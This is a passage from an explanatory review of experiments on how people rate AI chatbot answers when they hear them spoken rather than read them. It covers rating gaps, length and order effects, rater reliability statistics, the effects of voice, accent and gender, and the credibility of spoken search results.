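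Whatever the cause, listeners' smaller gaps are a problem for anyone who turns scores into preference data with a fixed cut-off. If a developer counted any gap under 25 points as a tie, most of the readers' preferences would still count, because their median gap was 34. The listeners' median was 20, so more than half of their preferences would become ties, even though each listener had chosen a winner. Broukhim and colleagues recommend using a separate cut-off for each modality or keeping the scores as they are.

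### Length counts for less by ear

Both groups gave higher scores to longer responses, but the effect was larger among readers. A response one standard deviation longer than average scored 4.92 points higher with readers and 3.52 points higher with listeners. When the researchers analysed both groups together, they estimated the gap between these effects at 1.53 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 3.02 (p = 0.045). The result is barely statistically significant, and they tested several differences between the groups, so another experiment of the same size could easily fail to find this one.

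A longer response may deserve a higher score because it includes an example, or a second option for someone who can't use the first, so neither figure measures only length bias. The difference between the two figures is more informative because both groups rated the same responses, and readers favored the longer ones more than listeners did.

The evidence is stronger for the basic claim that readers rate longer responses higher. Chen and colleagues analysed about 29,000 scores that PRISM's original users gave to the first responses in their conversations. They compared responses to the same prompt and controlled for other features, such as lists, relevance and which model wrote the response. A response one standard deviation longer scored 5.56 points more. When they compared two responses from the same model later in a conversation, the same difference in length corresponded to 1.84 points.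 They measured length differently from Broukhim and colleagues, so the two studies' effect sizes are not directly comparable.

Listeners gave longer responses higher scores, while those in Cho and colleagues' experiment complained that answers were too long. This difference may be due to the length of the answers. Those that drew complaints probably lasted a minute or more, while a typical PRISM answer lasts about 20 seconds. Another sentence may improve a 20-second answer but make a 70-second one tiresome. Broukhim and colleagues fitted a straight line to the scores, which cannot show whether scores start to fall beyond a certain length. The two experiments also asked different questions, and a listener could give a long answer a high overall score and still say, if asked, that it was too long.

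Together, the experiments fit the prediction that listeners rate short answers higher than readers do, and that this gap disappears as answers get longer. For PRISM responses of average length, listeners' scores were 6.2 points higher, and the gap shrank by about 1.5 points for each standard deviation of extra length. At that rate, it would close only at about four standard deviations above the average length, so the responses were too short to show where that happens. Comparing the two experiments cannot show this either, because they used different models, voices, questions and scales. A direct test would give readers and listeners short, medium and long versions of the same answers.

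### Order and effort

Both groups favored the response that came second. Listeners scored a response 2.6 points lower when it came first than when it came second. For readers, the estimated gap was 3.1 points, and the difference between the groups could easily be due to chance (p = 0.73). A bias of this size matters little when someone prefers one response by 28 points, but it can change which of two closely rated responses scores higher.

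According to the theory behind the polling experiments, listeners should favour the last option and readers the first. This experiment did not support that prediction, but it did not fully test it. Readers saw the responses one after the other, to match the listeners' task, whereas people who label written responses often see both side by side. The recency effect may come from encountering responses in sequence, whether people read or hear them. The estimated difference between the groups is also imprecise. Its confidence interval is consistent with readers having almost no recency effect or one more than twice as strong as the listeners'.

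In 214 of their 920 trials (23%), listeners replayed the first response after hearing the second, which may have helped them compare the two. A rater without a replay button would have to rely on memory, and people using smart speakers rarely hear two answers to compare.

Listeners spent an average of 136 seconds on each pair and readers spent 79, and whole sessions lasted 47 and 27 minutes respectively. Some of the extra time went on rating the audio quality of both clips, which readers did not do. Both groups got faster with practice, but readers improved more because listeners could not speed up the clips. Neither group's scores drifted up or down over the session, so there was no sign that tiredness changed their standards.

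Listeners took longer than readers but found the task about equally difficult. Broukhim and colleagues conclude that the extra time reflects the pace of speech rather than more mental effort. But each person did only one version of the task and may have judged its difficulty against other online surveys. Cho and colleagues' annotators did both versions and found the spoken answers slightly harder to understand. The responses from PRISM may also have been too short to strain listeners' memory much.

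### The reasons people gave

Raters could explain their choice in a text box. They wrote 658 comments, 347 of them from listeners. Broukhim and colleagues counted how many comments in each group contained each of 223 common words, treating variants such as "help" and "helpful" as the same word. They then set aside words that referred to the modality. Of the remaining words, listeners used "user" and "help" more often than readers did, and readers used "detail", "give" and "response" more often.

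The researchers think listeners consider whether an answer serves the person who asked, while readers examine how deep and specific it is. That fits Geipel and Keysar's theory that reading encourages analysis. It also fits the length results, since longer answers usually contain more detail.

Word counts are weak evidence for a claim about how people think. "Detail" could appear in praise for a thorough answer or in a complaint about a tedious one. Only about a third of choices came with a comment, and commenters may differ from the rest. One person could also write up to 20 comments, so a few listeners who often wrote "the user" could produce much of the difference. The statistical test treated every comment as independent, which makes such a pattern look more certain than it is.

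People may also be wrong about why they chose a response. Chen and colleagues give some reason to trust comments about concrete features. In PRISM, participants who had asked for shorter answers in their written feedback gave length less weight when scoring other conversations. Reasons that named a broad quality, such as helpfulness, reflected how people felt about the response more than any feature the researchers could measure. By that standard, readers' mentions of "detail" are better evidence of what affected their scores than listeners' mentions of "help", which could mean little more than that they liked the answer.

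For example, when one user asked for an interesting fact about fish, response A gave three facts with explanations and response B gave one. Readers preferred A by 82 points to 48, and one complained that B had given only a single fact. Listeners preferred B by 91 to 58, and one wrote that A "went off course" because the user had asked for one fact. Both groups noticed that A gave more facts, but only the readers counted this in its favor.

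Another user wanted something light to watch. Response B made a reasonable suggestion, then invented more of the conversation. Readers called this "extra junk" but scored B at 68, slightly above A's 66. Listeners scored B at 34 and A at 75, and one said B "just went off the rails". Readers can see where the useful part of an answer ends and ignore the rest, but listeners in this experiment had to hear all of it. So although listeners were generally kinder to the weaker response, they could be much harsher about a fault they couldn't skip.

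These are two of the three largest disagreements among the 100 prompts. Each average comes from only eight to ten scores, so the most extreme differences are likely due in part to chance and would probably be smaller with new raters.

### Which answers the results apply to

In both experiments, listeners heard answers that a model had written to be read on a screen. Cho and colleagues' listeners mainly objected that the answers contained too much, which a developer can reduce by asking the model to write for speech. Their results therefore apply to a chatbot's ordinary answers read aloud, and ratings might drop less, or not at all, for a voice assistant with better wording. The invented dialogue in the film recommendation came from the language model, not from the use of speech, and such errors may be less common in newer models than in those from 2023.

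The main results from Broukhim and colleagues also depend on a single synthetic voice. They later tried three others on 30 of the prompts, and the smaller rating gap did not appear as clearly with all of them. Their listeners read the earlier conversation on the screen, whereas someone talking to a smart speaker has to remember the earlier turns as well as the answer. The raters were all in the United States and mostly native English speakers. Less fluent listeners might find the same clips harder to follow.

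Finally, Broukhim and colleagues removed anything that raters might find offensive, discriminatory or distressing. This excluded exchanges in which a model refuses a request or says something harmful. A refusal might seem ruder when spoken than when read, or a gentle voice might soften it, but neither experiment can show which.

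## Whether listeners and readers prefer different responses

Listeners could give higher scores and smaller rating gaps than readers and still prefer the same responses. To check, Broukhim and colleagues compared which response to each prompt got the higher average score from each group. Readers and listeners favored the same response on 53 of the 100 prompts, close to the 50 or so expected if the two groups' choices were unrelated (p = 0.31).

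Broukhim and colleagues conclude that developers cannot assume readers' preferences will carry over to speech. If the 53% agreement reflects a real difference in taste, readers' preference labels are wrong for listeners almost half the time. But it is evidence about listening only if two groups of readers would have agreed more often than that. The figure is also imprecise because it comes from only 100 prompts, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 43% to 63%.

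### Agreement on clear and close pairs

The 53% includes prompts on which a group's two averages were almost equal. The researchers therefore set a minimum gap between the averages and counted only the prompts on which both groups exceeded it. As they raised the minimum, agreement rose steadily to well above 53%, although fewer prompts qualified. They also tried a stricter count that treated a clear winner in one group and a near tie in the other as a disagreement. By that count, agreement fell until the minimum reached about 10 points.

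They conclude that readers and listeners agree when preferences are strong and disagree when the choice is unclear. That may be true, but two groups of readers would show the same pattern by chance. Judging by the spread of scores on 30 of the prompts, the average gap between two responses has a standard error of about 10 points when nine readers score them. If readers in general scored response A 3 points above response B, a group of nine would still put B ahead about 38% of the time, and two such groups would pick the same winner only 53% of the time. If A were 20 points ahead, they would pick the same winner about 95% of the time.

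### How many raters a reliable score needs

How much chance matters depends on how consistently people rate. The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures this consistency by dividing the variation in scores into three parts. The first comes from real differences between responses, and the second from some raters being stricter than others. The third is everything else, including personal taste and lapses of attention. ICC(2,1), the reliability of a single rater's scores, is the first part divided by the total. On 30 prompts that Broukhim and colleagues used for a follow-up experiment, the three parts for listeners were 109, 164 and 357, so the ICC was 109/630, or 0.17. On all 100 prompts, it was 0.312 for listeners and 0.241 for readers.

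Averaging the scores of several raters keeps the real differences and shrinks the rest. If r is the reliability of one rater, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k raters:

ICC(k) = k r / (1 + (k − 1) r)

The formula follows from dividing the unwanted variation by k while leaving the real differences unchanged. It assumes that any extra raters are like the existing ones.

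Wong and Paritosh (2022) tested the formula in *k-Rater Reliability* using ratings of how similar two words are. They collected 13 ratings for each of 353 word pairs, then collected a second round of 13. Across the two rounds, reliability was 0.574 for single ratings and 0.940 for averages of 13. The formula closely predicted this increase from only two ratings per word pair.

Each response in the experiment by Broukhim and colleagues had about nine raters. The formula gives a reliability of 0.81 for 9.2 listeners and 0.74 for 8.9 readers, and both figures match the values they report. The table shows the same calculation for other group sizes.

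| Raters per response | Reliability, listeners | Reliability, readers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| 7 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

By a common convention, reliability is moderate from 0.5 and good from 0.75. Reaching 0.75 takes about seven listeners or ten readers. Broukhim and colleagues recommend three raters for moderate reliability and about nine for good, but nine is slightly too few for readers on these figures. They also report somewhat higher single-rater reliability, 0.333 for listeners and 0.295 for readers, which would lower the number needed for good reliability to about six listeners or seven readers. On both sets of figures, listeners were at least as consistent as readers, and the small difference could be due to chance.

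However, we can't infer much from an ICC of 0.8 about how often a second group of raters would choose the same winners. Suppose that both answers to one prompt deserve 80 points and both answers to another deserve 50. Raters could agree closely about all four scores, which would raise the ICC, but chance would still decide the winner of each pair. Conversely, the ICC falls when some raters are stricter than others, even though strictness doesn't affect which of two responses a rater prefers.

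### Why the raters' choices seemed random

The researchers also measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares how often raters disagree with how often they would disagree by chance:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The nominal version treats "A", "tie" and "B" as unrelated labels, so it counts A versus a tie as the same amount of disagreement as A versus B. Nominal alpha was 0.010 among listeners and 0.031 among readers, so agreement in both groups was close to chance.

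The labels probably caused this. "A" meant the response that came first, and the order varied between raters. If eight people all prefer the same response, but four hear it first and four hear it second, the data contain four votes for A and four for B, so complete agreement looks like an even split. The recency effect also adds some real disagreement.

When Broukhim and colleagues corrected the labels for order and treated a tie as halfway between A and B, alpha rose to 0.157 for listeners and 0.217 for readers. Both values are clearly above zero, although some of the rise comes from counting a tie as only a partial disagreement. The difference between the groups could be due to chance. In both groups, people agreed more often than chance would predict, but two people who rated the same pair still often disagreed about which response was better.

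### How often a group agrees with itself

Disagreement within groups limits how much agreement there can be between them. Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021), in *Cross-replication Reliability*, worked out this limit for experiments that repeat a rating task with different people or instructions. If individual raters agree weakly, even a perfect repetition of the experiment will agree weakly with the original. Broukhim and colleagues measured the agreement inside each group on 30 of their prompts. They split the readers at random into two halves, counted the prompts on which both halves picked the same winner, and repeated this 400 times. On average, the two halves agreed on 54.3% of prompts. Two halves of the listeners agreed on 56.4%. These noise floors have wide 95% intervals, from 43% to 67% for readers and from 43% to 70% for listeners. By the researchers' rule, agreement between groups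 shows a real difference only if it falls below the interval, and the 53% agreement between readers and listeners does not.

The comparison is not quite fair, because half a group has only four or five raters per response, while the 53% comes from full groups, which should be more consistent. It is possible to adjust for this, although Broukhim and colleagues do not do so. Suppose that the average gaps follow a normal distribution centred on zero, so that each response in a pair is equally likely to win. If two groups' gaps have a correlation of r, then:

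P(same winner) = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

A correlation of 0 gives 50% agreement, and a correlation of 1 gives 100%. Agreement of 54.3% between halves of the readers therefore implies a correlation of about 0.13, and 56.4% between halves of the listeners implies 0.20. These correlations are reliabilities for half a group. Applying the Spearman-Brown formula with k = 2 gives full-group reliabilities of 0.24 for readers and 0.33 for listeners.

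If people had the same true preferences whether they read or listened, the expected correlation between the two full groups would be the square root of 0.24 × 0.33, or 0.28. With that correlation, the first formula predicts that readers and listeners would agree on only about 59 of 100 prompts. They actually agreed on 53, six fewer than expected, and a count like this has a standard error of about five.

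On that estimate, the 53% is compatible with identical preferences. The result is so noisy that it is also compatible with completely unrelated preferences, which would give 50%.

But 59% may be too low a benchmark. The 30 prompts all came from later in a conversation, when both responses usually came from the same model and were harder to tell apart. A single reader's reliability was 0.085 on these prompts, compared with 0.241 on the full set, and a single listener's was 0.173, compared with 0.312. The winners on all 100 prompts were therefore probably more consistent. If they were as consistent as the scores, which had reliabilities of 0.74 for readers and 0.81 for listeners, identical preferences would produce about 78% agreement, and 53% would be strong evidence of a real difference. But 78% is probably too high, because the same assumption gives 68% on the 30 prompts, where the winners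 themselves give 59%.

Agreement between individual raters and their group suggests that the winners were noisy on the full set too. A randomly chosen listener picked the same winner as the whole group on 60% of prompts, and a randomly chosen reader did so on 61%. These figures can't be compared directly with the noise floors because each rater's own scores are part of the group's average. If all nine raters scored at random, each would still match the group about 61% of the time. Tied scores from individual raters may have lowered the observed figures, so the choices were probably better than random, but not by much on most prompts.

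Different groups of listeners also often disagreed with each other. In the follow-up experiment, a new group heard the earlier conversation as well as the two responses, with the responses in the same voice as before. The new listeners' winner matched the original listeners' on 50% of the 30 prompts and the readers' on 60%. If listening had a strong and consistent effect on preferences, the two groups of listeners should have agreed more. This is weak evidence, because the two percentages differ by only three prompts and ten of the 22 new listeners gave nearly the same score to everything. A second new group heard the conversation in two voices, and its winners matched those of the first new group on 50% of prompts.

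No independent team appears to have repeated the comparison yet, but someone could answer much of the question with the ratings Broukhim and colleagues have released. This would mean pooling the readers and listeners, dividing them at random into two mixed groups thousands of times, and counting how often the mixed groups agree across all 100 prompts. The researchers already used this method to compare readers' and listeners' ICCs. If the mixed groups agreed about 59% of the time, the 53% agreement between readers and listeners would be little evidence that modality matters, but if they agreed 75% of the time, modality would almost certainly be changing which responses win.

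### Evidence for differences on particular prompts

Broukhim and colleagues also modelled how far listening shifted the gap between the two responses to each prompt. This evidence does not depend on counting winners. They found no average shift towards either response (p = 0.458), as expected, since there is no reason why the responses labelled A should generally suit speech better than those labelled B. But the shift varied from prompt to prompt, with a standard deviation of 12.93 points, and a model that allowed for this variation fitted the data much better than one that did not (p < 0.001).

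If those shifts follow a normal distribution, listening changes the gap by more than 13 points on about a third of prompts, which would reverse many close preferences. This estimate is better evidence of a real effect than the 53% figure, because the model uses the size of each person's gap and accounts for random variation between raters.

This variation does not prove that listeners and readers prefer different responses, though, because listeners generally gave smaller gaps. Suppose readers prefer A by 40 points on one prompt and B by 40 on another, and listeners prefer the same responses by 28. The gap then moves 12 points towards B on the first prompt and 12 points towards A on the second. The average shift is zero and the shifts vary, as in the model, but both groups still prefer the same response on each prompt. Smaller gaps could therefore explain part of the 12.93 points. To find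 out how much they don't explain, researchers would need to put both groups' gaps on a common scale before fitting the model.

The best evidence that winners really change comes from the 40 prompts that make sense only with the earlier conversation. Readers and listeners had different winners on 68% of these, compared with 35% of the prompts that made sense alone. Noise can explain disagreement on half the prompts, but it cannot easily explain a higher rate. If each winner were a coin toss, the two groups would disagree on 27 or more of the 40 prompts only about 2% of the time.

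One possible reason is that everyone read the earlier conversation on the screen. Readers could look from a response to the message it answered, while listeners had to connect what they heard with what they had read. A response that repeated part of the question might then have helped listeners but seemed redundant to readers. Nobody has tested this explanation. The difference could also be due to chance, because there are many ways to divide 100 prompts into two kinds and a few would show a large difference by luck. In the follow-up, the new listeners disagreed with the readers on only 40% of the 30 prompts. All 30 had an earlier conversation, but some may not have depended on it.

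### The three largest reversals

Broukhim and colleagues ranked the prompts by how much the readers' gap differed from the listeners', and examined the top three. The request for an interesting fact about fish ranked first, with a difference of 67 points; readers preferred three facts and listeners preferred one. The film recommendation that ran on into an invented conversation ranked third, with a difference of 44 points, and listeners marked it down heavily.

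A request for a professional wrestling story lasting six months had the second-largest difference, at 46 points. Response B told the richer story, but it crowned the champion after three months and stopped partway through. Readers gave B 45 points and A 73, while listeners gave B 90 and A 73. One listener wrote, "B has glitch sounds. B tells a much better story though." The researchers suggest that people can check a story's structure at a glance on the page, but not easily during 72 seconds of narration. That fits the idea that listening makes it harder to judge how the parts of an answer fit together. Listeners also seem to have missed an error, since the user had asked for six months.

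In the fish example, a developer should probably follow the listeners' preference, because someone who asks aloud for one fact may be better served by one fact. But the wrestling story was incomplete whether people heard or read it, and a reward model trained on the listeners' scores would learn not to penalize incomplete answers.

The researchers picked these three prompts for being extreme, so they are not typical. With about nine raters in each group, the largest difference among 100 prompts would be around 40 points even if modality had no effect. The fish result is well above that, but the other two are close to it. The film recommendation is barely a reversal, because listeners clearly preferred one response while readers had almost no preference. The researchers avoided the most extreme prompts in their follow-up experiments because chance had probably exaggerated their differences.

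They hypothesize from the examples that readers give more credit for content they can check, while listeners give more credit for content that is pleasant to experience. The fish example fits this only loosely, since both answers contained facts that anyone could check.

### Whether the type of prompt matters

If the hypothesis is right, listeners' and readers' preferences should differ more for stories than for factual questions. To test for such patterns, the researchers had language models sort the prompts into types instead of choosing the categories themselves. Two models from different families assigned the same type to 75% of prompts. The table shows the types with at least three prompts.

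| Type of prompt | Prompts | Average difference between readers' and listeners' gaps | Different winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended request for information | 6 | 27.3 points | 33% |
| Creative writing | 3 | 23.1 | 67% |
| Follow-up request | 12 | 18.1 | 83% |
| Recommendation | 10 | 17.3 | 40% |
| Small talk | 4 | 17.0 | 25% |
| Opinion or advice | 30 | 14.7 | 60% |
| Explanation | 7 | 13.2 | 29% |
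| Factual question | 25 | 12.8 | 36% |

Factual questions had the smallest differences, as the research on comprehension would predict. Explanations had the next smallest, even though listeners should find it harder to follow how the parts of an explanation fit together. The two types with the largest differences contain only six and three prompts, and one of the three creative prompts is the wrestling story.

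Prompt type did not reliably predict how much modality mattered. The difference in length between the two responses explained 5% of the variation. Adding prompt type raised this to 13%, an increase that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.22), though with so few prompts of most types, the test could have missed a moderate effect. Follow-up requests stood out, with listeners and readers preferring different responses on ten of 12. This fits the result for prompts that depend on earlier conversation but adds little to it, because many of the same prompts are probably in both groups. For now, developers who can afford only a few listeners cannot reliably predict which prompts most need them.

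## How the choice of voice changes ratings of the same words

Every listener in the main experiment by Broukhim and colleagues heard the answers in the same female synthetic voice, so their higher scores and smaller rating gaps could come from listening in general or from something about that voice. The researchers ran two smaller experiments to find out which. Other studies have kept the words the same and changed the voice's sound quality, expressiveness, accent or gender.

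### Sound quality

Listeners rated an answer 7.8 points higher when they rated its audio one standard deviation higher, but better sound may not be the cause. A listener in a good mood might have rated both higher. The sound itself varied little because one voice read all 200 responses and the researchers had replaced the faulty clips, so much of the variation in audio ratings probably came from the listeners.

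Whatever its cause, the link explains little of the effects of length and order. When Broukhim and colleagues adjusted for audio scores, the extra points for a longer response fell only from 3.5 to 3.3, and the advantage of coming second fell from 2.6 to 2.3.

In *Good Sound, Good Research*, Newman and Schwarz (2018) played people the same conference talks and radio interviews with scientists in high or low audio quality. People thought less of both the research and the researcher when the audio was poor. According to USC Today, the 97 participants in the first experiment watched one talk with good sound and another with poor sound. Some of them may have rated a talk lower because poor sound made it hard to follow.

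Walter-Terrill, Ongchoco and Scholl (2025), in *Superficial auditory (dis)fluency biases higher-level social judgment*, tried to rule that out with recordings that sounded tinny, as if from a cheap microphone, but were still easy to understand. More than 5,100 people took part, according to Scientific American's *To Win Trust and Admiration, Fix Your Microphone*. Each heard one short script from a job applicant, a possible romantic partner or someone describing a car accident. Listeners judged the speaker less favorably when the recording was tinny, whether the voice was human or synthetic. For a job applicant with a synthetic voice, the clear recording raised willingness to hire by 0.43 standard deviations, which means the average person who heard it gave a higher rating than about 67% of those who heard the tinny one.

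A smaller replication, *Replication of Superficial Auditory (Dis)fluency Biases Higher-Level Social Judgment* (Barnstone, 2025), did not find the effect. It used the original job recordings and ratings from 217 people. Average willingness to hire was 68.4 out of 100 for the clear versions and 66.5 for the tinny ones. Adjusted for the type of voice, the difference was about 3 points (95% confidence interval −3 to 9). On this scale, the original effect would be about 10 points for the synthetic voice and 8 for the human one. The replication therefore suggests that the effect is smaller than the first experiments implied, but not that it is zero.

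Barnstone found a much larger difference. People rated the applicant 74 when a man read the statement and 59 when a synthetic voice read it. Some of that difference may arise because a computer's voice is odd for a job applicant, as it wouldn't be for an AI assistant. The synthetic voice was also several years old. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, listeners could not always tell newer AI voices from recordings of people.

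When listeners compare two AI answers, poor sound matters most if it affects only one of them. If the software garbles a word in one clip, listeners may prefer the other for that reason alone. Replacing faulty clips before anyone rates them is safer than asking raters to ignore the problem, which may not be enough. In *Audiovisual quality impacts assessments of job candidates in video interviews*, people rated candidates as less hirable when the picture and sound were poor, even after an explicit warning not to let quality influence them.

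### Three more voices

In their voice experiment, Broukhim and colleagues had three new voices read the responses to 30 of the original 100 prompts. They recruited 48 new listeners, 15 to 17 for each voice. The figures for text and for the original voice come from the raters in the main experiment and cover only the same 30 prompts. The researchers measured expressiveness by pitch variation, which is how much a voice rises and falls compared with the original voice.

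| Version | Words per minute | Pitch variation | Average rating gap when choosing a winner | Extra points for a response one standard deviation longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | – | – | 41.4 | 5.3 |
| Original female voice (Kokoro) | 158 | 1.00 | 29.3 | 4.7 |
| Male voice (Kokoro) | 144 | 1.47 | 28.1 | 1.8 |
| Second female voice (Qwen3-TTS) | 131 | 1.08 | 26.1 | 3.0 |
| Most expressive voice (Chatterbox) | 200 | 1.90 | 36.7 | 6.7 |

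The gaps were about as small with the male voice and the second female voice as with the original voice, so the effect is not specific to one voice or one piece of software. After adjustment for how widely each person spread their scores, the gaps for these two voices were still smaller than the readers' gaps, but the evidence was a little weaker (p = 0.06 and 0.08, corrected for the number of comparisons).

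The most expressive voice produced ratings closest to those for text. The researchers estimate that it closed about 61% of the difference between the original voice and text, and they suggest that a flat, neutral voice makes responses seem more alike. But the experiment was too small to establish this. The gaps between responses were not reliably larger with the expressive voice than with the original voice (an estimated difference of 6.9 points, with an interval from −5.1 to 18.8), and they were not reliably smaller than the gaps for readers.

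The expressive voice also differed from the original in speaker, software and speed, as Broukhim and colleagues point out. Speed explains the results at least as well as expressiveness does. The average gap rose with each increase in speed, from 26.1 for the slowest voice to 28.1, 29.3 and 36.7 for the fastest. It did not always rise with pitch variation, since the male voice's pitch varied nearly 50% more than the original's but its gap was slightly smaller. A faster voice gives listeners less time to forget the first response before they have heard the second. However, there were only four voices, and the three smallest gaps are too close together for their order to mean much. Researchers could separate the two explanations by playing the expressive clips at the original voice's speed and speeding up the original clips.

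Inconsistency between clips is another possible cause. The expressive voice's average pitch varied more from clip to clip than the original's did, so two responses to the same prompt could sound less alike. Listeners may have scored them further apart partly for that reason, regardless of their wording.

Poor sound does not seem to explain the gaps. Listeners scored the audio quality of the second female voice 18.5 points below the original's, yet the two voices had similar gaps. They scored the expressive voice's audio about as highly as the original's. The second female voice could also help settle whether poor sound lowers the score for an answer. If it does, the same 60 responses should have scored lower on average in that voice than in the original.

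The voice also changed how much listeners favored longer responses (p = 0.003). Listeners to the male voice favored them only slightly, while listeners to the expressive voice favored them more than readers did. The main experiment's finding that length matters less to listeners than to readers may therefore hold only for some voices. Speaking speed could be a factor here too, because an extra 50 words take 15 seconds at 200 words a minute and 23 seconds at 131. The advantage of coming second did not differ detectably between voices.

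### Expressiveness that suits the words

People who compare voices directly care about expression. Askable Labs (2026), a company with its own panel of raters, had 17 text-to-speech models read 100 emotional passages from interviews. Raters made 15,217 comparisons of the same words in different voices, including the original human recordings. Scores for emotion and tone predicted overall preference better than scores for naturalness or accuracy. But the same people gave all these scores at the same time, so a general liking for a voice could have raised them together, as with the audio scores in the experiment by Broukhim and colleagues.

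In their comments, raters complained about flat delivery 1,128 times, the wrong emotion 500 times and too much emotion 452 times. Eight of the 17 models scored higher than the human recordings, partly because the recordings had background noise and muffled sound. When a rater complained about the quality of a human recording, that recording lost the comparison about three-quarters of the time.

These raters were choosing a voice, and none of them read the passages instead, so the results cannot show whether expression changes people's opinion of an answer. The passages were also stories of frustration or excitement. An answer about how long to boil an egg has little emotion to convey, and a dramatic reading of it would probably annoy people. But the complaints about wrong and excessive emotion suggest that expression can help one response and hurt another. A voice that sounds cheerful throughout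 may suit a holiday recommendation but spoil an answer about a bereavement, which could reverse a preference between two responses.

The same setting may also have different effects in different voices. In *Exploring the Interplay Between Voice, Personality, and Gender in Human-Agent Interactions* (2026), researchers used one procedure to make introverted and extroverted versions of synthetic voices. Listeners could tell the versions apart when the voice was female but not when it was male. The researchers note that they did not control the voices' accents and intonation, so the difference may come from the particular voices rather than their gender.

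### Hearing the earlier conversation

Listeners in the main experiment read the earlier conversation on a screen. To test whether this affected the gaps, Broukhim and colleagues used the two follow-up groups who heard it instead. One group of 22 heard both the user and the assistant in the original female voice, while the screen showed who was speaking. The other group of 23 heard a male voice for the user and the female voice for the assistant. Both groups rated responses in the female voice.

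On these 30 prompts, which only partly overlapped with those in the voice experiment, the average gap was 31.9 points for readers and 19.0 for the original listeners. It was 16.5 for the group who heard the conversation in one voice and 29.1 for the group who heard it in two. Hearing the conversation apparently brought listeners closer to readers only when they heard it in two voices. The difference between the two new groups was unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.015), but it was less certain after adjusting for how people used the scale (p = 0.12).

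In the one-voice group, the reliability of a single rater was only 0.03, largely because ten people gave nearly the same score to everything. Only two of those who heard two voices did this. Such raters have small gaps however they perceive the responses, so they could have produced the result. To check, the researchers split the group by how long people took over each pair. The slower half had an average gap of 19.6, almost the same as the original listeners, while the faster half's scores showed no consistent differences between responses. This is reassuring, but the researchers chose the check after seeing the data, and the slower half had only about 11 people.

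They also used an equivalence test to compare the one-voice group with the original listeners. An ordinary test can miss a real difference if the experiment is small. An equivalence test instead checks whether the data rule out any difference larger than the researchers would consider unimportant. Here the limit was 14.1 points, the estimated difference between readers and the original listeners. The one-voice group's gaps were an estimated 3.4 points smaller than the original listeners', with a 90% confidence interval from 9.7 points smaller to 2.9 points larger. This whole interval is within the limit, so the groups count as equivalent. But the limit is generous, because two groups could differ by more than half the effect of modality and still pass.

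Two voices may have helped people follow who said what, and so judge whether a response fitted the conversation. The male voice could also have made the female voice more noticeable when the responses began. Using two voices for the conversation and a third for the responses would help separate these explanations.

The two-voice group scored the two responses further apart than the original listeners did, but its members agreed less about which responses deserved the higher scores. A single rater's reliability was 0.07 in the two-voice group, compared with 0.17 among the original listeners. The larger gaps therefore do not mean that the group's judgments were more accurate or its preferences more trustworthy.

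The two-voice condition is still the closest of the three to ordinary use, because people who talk to an assistant hear their own voice and then a different one. It also produced the gaps closest to the readers'. The small gaps in the main experiment may therefore overstate the difference between reading a chatbot's answer and hearing one in a real conversation.

### Accent and perceived gender

An accent can change ratings in two ways, according to *Essentialist beliefs about accented speakers moderate the effect of processing fluency*. Listeners may apply a stereotype about the group they think the speaker belongs to, or they may find the speech hard to process and blame the speaker for it. Only the second effect should fade as listeners get used to the accent.

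Much of the evidence on AI voices concerns accent. *Exploring How Agent Voice Accents Shape Human-AI Collaboration in K-12 Group Learning* (2026) reviews earlier work and reports that people tend to credit an assistant with more expertise when it shares their linguistic background, even if it performs identically. It also reports that listeners find British accents more credible and consider voices with Black accents less competent but friendlier and funnier. These biases may be weaker when a voice is clearly synthetic. If so, they could grow as synthetic voices become harder to distinguish from human ones.

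Few users can choose a voice that sounds like them. Many of the people interviewed for *It's not a representation of me* (2025) felt that American and British accents dominate AI voices, and some had never heard an AI voice with their own accent. Some expected to trust a local accent more, but their predictions are weaker evidence than their ratings of answers in each accent would be.

*From Seeing it to Experiencing it* (Bokkahalli Satish, Teleki and colleagues, 2026) tested accent, gender and trust in spoken AI, but it changed the user's voice rather than the assistant's, so it doesn't show how the assistant's voice affects ratings. In the experiment, 24 people asked questions aloud, and software sometimes converted their voices to another accent or gender before they heard a response. Another 19 people only listened to recorded exchanges. For harmless answers, trust averaged 3.5 out of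 5 among people whose voices the software had converted, compared with 3.1 among those who only listened. Taking part in the exchange could explain that difference as easily as the change of voice.

The same researchers played identical questions in 12 voices to three models that take in speech directly. One model's answers to Eastern European women averaged 18 fewer words than its answers to Eastern European men. In a study of live conversations with such models, two people can ask the same question and get different words because their voices differ, so a difference in their ratings may come from the answers and not from how they heard them.

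As for gender, *Sexualised synthetic personas encode and amplify gendered power asymmetries through voice* (2026) varied the voice and the text separately. It gave male and female synthetic voices flirtatious styles, and listeners perceived the two differently even when the words were the same. But that style is extreme, and the listeners judged the voices rather than the quality of an answer. Broukhim and colleagues ran a closer test, using a male voice from the same software as their original female voice. The average rating gaps for the two voices differed by only about one point. The male voice was also slower and more varied in pitch, which could have hidden a small effect of gender. Broukhim and colleagues did not vary accent.

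## Whether spoken answers are believed more than written ones

In most experiments comparing the credibility of spoken and written answers, people found the same words slightly more credible when they heard them than when they read them. But many of these experiments changed something else as well, such as the device the answer supposedly came from. When researchers asked whether people would buy a recommended product, text was sometimes more persuasive than speech.

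### The same search result, read or heard

Gaiser and Utz ran two online experiments with 399 and 398 people in Germany. They preregistered both, publishing their plans before collecting data. Each participant received six answers from an invented service called Yoursearch. One group read the answers, each laid out like a single search engine result. The other group heard an Alexa voice say the same words.

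The questions concerned health risks, simple facts and what to do in a particular situation. On each subject, one answer was true and the other contained false information. For example, the advice on stopping a nosebleed was correct, but the advice on meeting a wolf included feeding it. Each answer cited a reputable source, a less reputable one or no source at all. Participants rated each answer's credibility from 1 to 7.

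| Average credibility | Readers, first experiment | Listeners, first experiment | Readers, second experiment | Listeners, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All answers | 5.44 | 5.66 | 5.54 | 5.75 |
| True answers | 5.79 | 5.79 | 5.84 | 5.94 |
| False answers | 5.16 | 5.48 | 5.24 | 5.56 |
| Reputable source | 5.65 | 5.80 | 5.60 | 5.81 |
| No source | 5.37 | 5.79 | 5.58 | 5.91 |

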